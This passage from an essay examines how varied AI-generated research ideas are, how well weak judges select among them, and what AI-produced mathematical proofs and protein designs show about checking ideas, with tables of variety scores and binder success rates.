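| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
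| GPT-4o, with randomly generated personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, drafting ideas and then revising them for variety | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, with a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, making existing ideas "bolder" twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per separate session | 0.452 |

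The four models' pooled ideas were more varied than those of any one model, and their variety was not significantly different from that of the students' ideas. So different companies' models were not interchangeable on this task. Personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, produced nearly as much variety as pooling, probably because they suggested different needs. The sonnets had little to do with products and hardly increased variety.

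Ideas from separate sessions varied least because the model couldn't see its earlier ideas and kept repeating the same answers. A system that sends the same prompt a thousand times in parallel has this problem. Asking for bolder ideas also reduced variety, because many of the revised products gained a scent. Training can narrow a model's ideas too. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-30B mostly proposed two simple changes.

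In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) tested newer models on stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. They asked each model for a response that would stand out from others it might give to the same task. This raised breadth by 0.04 to 0.06 and used only about 10% more text. A stronger method was to have the model first plan five broad directions, then divide the responses equally among them. Combining the two gave the best balance of variety, quality and cost. There is less evidence that either method works for research ideas, where a direction also has to be scientifically sensible.

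Responses may score as more varied without containing more distinct ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their prompts to ask for startling metaphors, embedding measures of variety rose sharply. The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. But the effective number of distinct ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that change could be due to chance.

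Changing which papers a model uses has had mixed effects on variety. In the earlier experiment that traced the influence of retrieved papers, using different sets of papers usually gave more variety than using none. Tang and Yang found that multi-step systems, most of which could search for more papers, produced ideas farther from the original five papers than a single prompt did. The breadth of the ideas hardly differed, ranging from 0.541 to 0.570 for these systems, compared with 0.546 for the single prompt. Scideator is designed to take ideas from distant fields, but its user study didn't measure whether this made the final set of ideas broader.

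A simpler approach is to generate more ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance from each student idea to the nearest GPT-4o idea. As the number of GPT-4o ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

### When staying close is the better choice

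A narrow set of ideas can still be better than a more varied one if its ideas are good enough. Suppose a model's 100 ideas amount to ten distinct ones, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 65%. With twenty distinct ideas that each have a 3% chance, it would be 46%.

In the product study, GPT-4's ideas were less varied than the students' but seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth by customers' interest in buying the product. The farther a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had proposed, the less customers wanted it. So, at least by this measure, GPT-4 did not miss many good ideas. However, customers were judging descriptions, and research ideas can lose their appeal once someone carries them out.

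Science also needs work that stays close to earlier studies. If a hospital's nap study fails because the beds were beside a noisy entrance, a nearly identical study with quieter beds is worth running. A surprising success needs repeating too, preferably on other wards.

People's ideas cluster too. Scientists in Bao's survey preferred hypotheses like their own, and those in the gap study mostly filled gaps near existing work. But scientists' habits vary with their training, equipment and colleagues, while thousands of laboratories can send similar prompts to the same few models. Ten psychologists who separately ask a model for ideas about nurses' memory could all plan the same nap study.

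## Choosing which ideas to test

A psychologist who has 100 different ideas about nurses' memory but money for only one study has to pick one. The quality of the chosen idea depends on how many ideas there were and how well the psychologist can tell the good ones from the bad. Language models have made it very easy to produce a long list, but the list helps only to the extent that the psychologist can pick good ideas from it.

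### What a longer list is worth

Suppose the true quality of the ideas follows a bell curve, and so do the scores a judge gives them. Measure both in standard deviations above the average, and let r be the correlation between them. If r is 1, the scores match quality exactly, and if r is 0, they are useless. An idea with a score of s has an expected quality of r × s, since part of any high score is error. So for the idea with the highest of N scores:

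expected quality = r × M(N)

M(N) is the average value of the highest of N random draws from a bell curve, which is about 2.5 for 100 draws. In Bao and colleagues' survey, no model judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. With that r, the best-looking of 100 ideas would be about 0.9 standard deviations better than average, while a perfect check would find one that is 2.5 better. The table gives the same figure for other lists and judges:

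| Number of ideas | r = 0.35 | r = 0.7 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

With the weak judge, going from 100 ideas to 10,000 adds less than half a standard deviation. Doubling r instead adds twice as much, with no new ideas. The weak judge would need about 100,000 ideas to match a perfect check of ten.

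A weak judge is more useful when real tests follow. Suppose the psychologist can run ten studies, each of which reveals one idea's true quality. If the ten ideas are picked at random, the best will average about 1.5. If they are the ten that the weak judge rated highest out of 100, the best will average about 2.1, fairly close to the 2.5 from testing all 100.

These figures depend on some generous assumptions. Near-copies count as one draw, so the Stanford agent's 4,000 candidates on a topic amounted to about 200. A judge can also be worse at the top of the range than elsewhere, as the NeurIPS committees were when they chose papers to highlight. And 0.35 is the correlation with scientists' opinions, while the correlation with how the ideas would turn out is unknown and could be lower. But a few scientific ideas are probably worth far more than a bell curve allows, which makes a good check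 even more valuable.

### Why the winner disappoints

The weak judge's favorite out of 100 has a score of 2.5 and an expected quality of 0.9. Anyone who believed the score will be disappointed, even if the study goes perfectly. This is regression to the mean. When people pick something because of an extreme score, its next score tends to be closer to the average, because the luck that helped it the first time doesn't repeat. If reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the ideas themselves:

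expected new score = average + reliability × (old score − average)

In the medical school's grant competition, one evaluator's score had a reliability of about 0.26. If the average proposal scored 5, a proposal that got an 8 from one evaluator would get, on average, 5 + 0.26 × 3 ≈ 5.8 from the next.

Luck in selection would not explain the falling scores in the Stanford execution study, even though the machine ideas were an agent's top picks. Luck in the agent's ranking would inflate the agent's own scores, but the reviewers had not selected the proposals. They read them fresh and had no reason to be too generous to them in particular.

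The machine ideas that researchers carried out had unusually high first scores, partly by luck. Regression to the mean could explain a fall to the average, but their scores ended well below it.

The agent and the reviewers may also make the same mistakes. The team had tested the agent's ranking method on how well it picked out accepted conference papers, so its rankings may well have matched reviewers' preferences. If both overrate ambitious plans, the agent would have selected the proposals that reviewers overrate, and the scores would then fall once those proposals were carried out. Carrying out some proposals drawn at random from the agent's pool would show how much this matters, because their scores should fall less.

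### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

Mathematics comes closest to matching the right-hand column of the table. A proof is either valid or not, and if someone writes it in the language Lean, a computer can check every step.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), so the model made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Almost all the results came from one agent working from one prompt, according to the company's statement in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

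A 9% success rate is tolerable here because a failed attempt uses only computing time, though it would be ruinous for a hospital running trials. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost between $100 and $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each of the roughly 234 full solutions. Calculating this requires knowing the number of failures. Willison (2026) noted that when OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, at under $2,000 each, it had not disclosed how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

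A long proof can require very little human checking. One of the October papers takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to exclude them. The Lean version of the claim is nine lines long. A mathematician has to read those lines to confirm that they state the right theorem, and the computer checks the proof.

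However, only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. The others had to wait for people to check them. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14.

Counterexamples can be even easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It states that if a quantity calculated from the function, called its Jacobian determinant, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then a function of the same kind can undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A reader can verify the counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which means no function can undo it. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*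 (2026), noted that this check is extremely quick, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the example.

Such results are also evidence about the quality of the models' ideas. Only 21% of the 372 successes are counterexamples, whereas most would be if the models had simply tried millions of candidates. The others include some ideas that experts found new, such as one in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, no fast method is likely to do even slightly better than the standard approximations. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, described OpenAI's proof as inventing "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

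Other proofs look more like Boden's combining. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his own favorite tricks in the solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". The trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another, had already been published, but seeing that it would work on both problems was a good idea. Sauer was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative. So the recombination argument fails here, both because at least one construction was new to an expert who had spent years on the problem and because the recombinations were valuable.

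In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) judged AI systems superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. According to the count behind this judgment, quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), 95 of the 300 problems in djbinder's ranking were resolved in 2026, only seven of them by people working without AI.

### Solving problems and finding them

In all of these cases, people had already posed the problem and judged it worth solving, which can be a large part of the work. Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, and it was useful for more than two decades before anyone proved it, because computer scientists could work out what would follow if it were true. A model that posed such a conjecture would make a contribution even if it proved nothing.

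Even a ready-made list of problems needs human judgment. AI systems have been working through hundreds of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which a mathematician named Bloom collected on a website (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Some were ambiguous, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. A solver that took the original wording literally could have answered a question Erdős didn't intend.

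There is less evidence about whether models can find good problems, and it is less favorable. Among the ideas Tang and Yang collected, only about one in ten had a research question not already in the source papers. Both experts in the RQ-Bench study preferred the human authors' questions to GPT-5.5's. However, although people had chosen the family of enzymes, Anthropic's agents picked out the strange DNA repeats from a huge survey without being told what to look for. All of this evidence comes either from models older than the one behind the October proofs or from a single case.

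How scientists use the models is also weak evidence. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 scientists. Scientists looking for a direction often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate, but when developing a specific question, they typically supplied the question themselves and asked for help refining or evaluating it. They may have found the model's questions poor, or may have had enough of their own.

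Proofs could contain better evidence, because a long proof needs intermediate claims, and choosing which of these to try to prove is a small version of finding a problem. The code that surprised Moshkovitz was not in the statement of the conjecture, so the model had to come up with it. But the obvious test of an intermediate claim is whether it helps prove the theorem, and a new research question has no such test. Outsiders also can't see how many bad claims the model tried first. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the attempts for only ten of the 372 results.

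Counting solved problems therefore leaves out the part of research that most interests users of an ideation system. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls such counts a crude metric and notes that paper submissions in some areas have doubled in less than a year, while the value of AI's contributions remains hard to quantify. Mathematicians could rate conjectures without being told whether a person or a model had posed them. But these ratings would have the same weaknesses as ratings of other ideas, and it took years to see how useful Khot's conjecture was.

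### Proteins that have to stick

Protein design falls between mathematics and the nap study. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, and designers try to invent small proteins, called binders, that do the same. Each design is in effect a hypothesis that the binder will stick to its target. Software can estimate whether it will, but the estimate is often wrong, and a laboratory needs weeks to make the protein and test it.

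Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a protein design test on 15 targets, most of them standard ones in the field. Two Claude models chose where on each target a designed protein should attach, ran existing design programs, improved the designs over several rounds and screened them by computer. They submitted 30 designs per target in each run. People gave no scientific guidance after the first prompt. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs and confirmed that 354 attached to their targets, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets.

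That is a success rate of 27%, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic gives as typical. The rate for each set-up depended on how the models worked:

| Model and method | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target per session | 35.1% |

The success rate is more impressive than the number of targets. If each design had only a 10% chance of binding, and the chances were independent, then at least one of 30 would bind 96% of the time:

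1 − 0.9^30 = 0.96

At the ordinary success rate, 30 laboratory tests per target should be enough to find a binder for most targets. A higher success rate matters most when tests are expensive or the target is difficult.

The designs' chances of success were also not independent. Success rates ranged from zero to 90% across targets. None of the 90 designs for one protein was confirmed to work; its smooth surface gives a binder little to hold. Mythos Preview also failed on TNFα, the target of the arthritis drug Humira, while the generally weaker Opus 4.8 succeeded. For a hard target, then, 30 more designs from the same model may be less useful than a few from another.

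Computer screening is the weak judge here, and laboratory work is the real test. That test is reliable but narrow, since a protein that binds tightly may still be useless as a medicine. Anthropic describes finding a good binder as just the first step toward a drug. Later steps, such as trials in patients, are far slower and more expensive, so ideas get harder to check as the question gets closer to what people want to know.

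### The growing backlog

Many scientists now have more hypotheses than they can test. The survey in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers who use AI save nearly seven hours a week on average, by their own estimate, and put most of that time into more research. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that 41% of the 637 American and British researchers surveyed had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint.

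Nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output, which would be almost two hours out of every seven saved.

These answers are consistent with ideas having become easier to produce but not easier to test, but they don't establish it. Researchers described their own backlogs from memory, and most did not report that theirs were growing. A backlog can also grow because of a lost grant or a broken instrument. The survey had no question about whether the waiting hypotheses were good, though Codreanu told Gamble that many were probably worth considering, since scientists had bothered to put them in the queue.

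A backlog of untested ideas can be useful. If the psychologist who can run ten studies and has a judge with an r of 0.35 starts with 100 ideas, the best of the ten tested would be about 2.1 standard deviations above average. With 1,000 ideas and the same ten studies, it would be about 2.4. Running twenty studies on the original 100 ideas would give about 2.3. Making the list ten times as long therefore helps slightly more than doubling the number of studies, and a model can write the longer list for much less than ten studies cost. This works only if the extra ideas are as good and as varied as the first 100, and if someone scores them all.

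Which ideas scientists take from the list also matters. About half of those surveyed said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also reported broader and more ambitious research agendas. A scientist with room for one experiment can sensibly choose an idea that is likely to work but would change little. If thousands of laboratories do the same, the riskier ideas will stay in the backlog, and nobody will learn which of them were right.

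### Tasks with and without a check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". A task is verifiable if success is easy to recognize, as with a Lean proof. In an open-ended task, someone has to decide what counts as success. Their evidence about open-ended tasks is the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers.

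The October proofs offer some support for this. The Unique Games paper has a Lean proof, but Moshkovitz found that the paper was too badly written for anyone to read without AI help and that its citations were often irrelevant. A computer can check whether a proof is valid but not whether it is clear, and the model did far better on validity than on clarity.

Still, two rejected papers aren't enough to show that the gap is growing. That would take repeated measurements on both kinds of task, and so far there is little more than a first measurement for open-ended tasks. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

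A deeper objection is that the boundary between the two kinds of task can move. Checking a long proof used to take expert referees months, and Lean has turned much of that work into a computation. Software that predicts how proteins fold now does part of the work of checking binders. Solving a hard problem also requires many decisions that nobody can check at the time, such as which approach to try and when to give up. If models learned to make those decisions well by being rewarded when the final result passed a check, the skill might carry over to research that has no such check. On this view, the two kinds of task differ only in whether anyone has built a good check for the field yet.

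That is a serious argument, and mathematics makes it more plausible than it was a year ago. But it assumes that models can design good tests, and a model may be bad at this even if it can pass tests designed by someone else. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied chose small, unsuitable tests for their hypotheses and then accepted the results.

Some checks also can't be made much faster. For example, it takes a month to find out whether nurses remember their training after a month. The psychologist could test them the next day instead and run thirty such studies in the same month. But a next-day score is only another estimate of how good the idea is, and its usefulness depends on how closely it correlates with what the nurses remember a month later.
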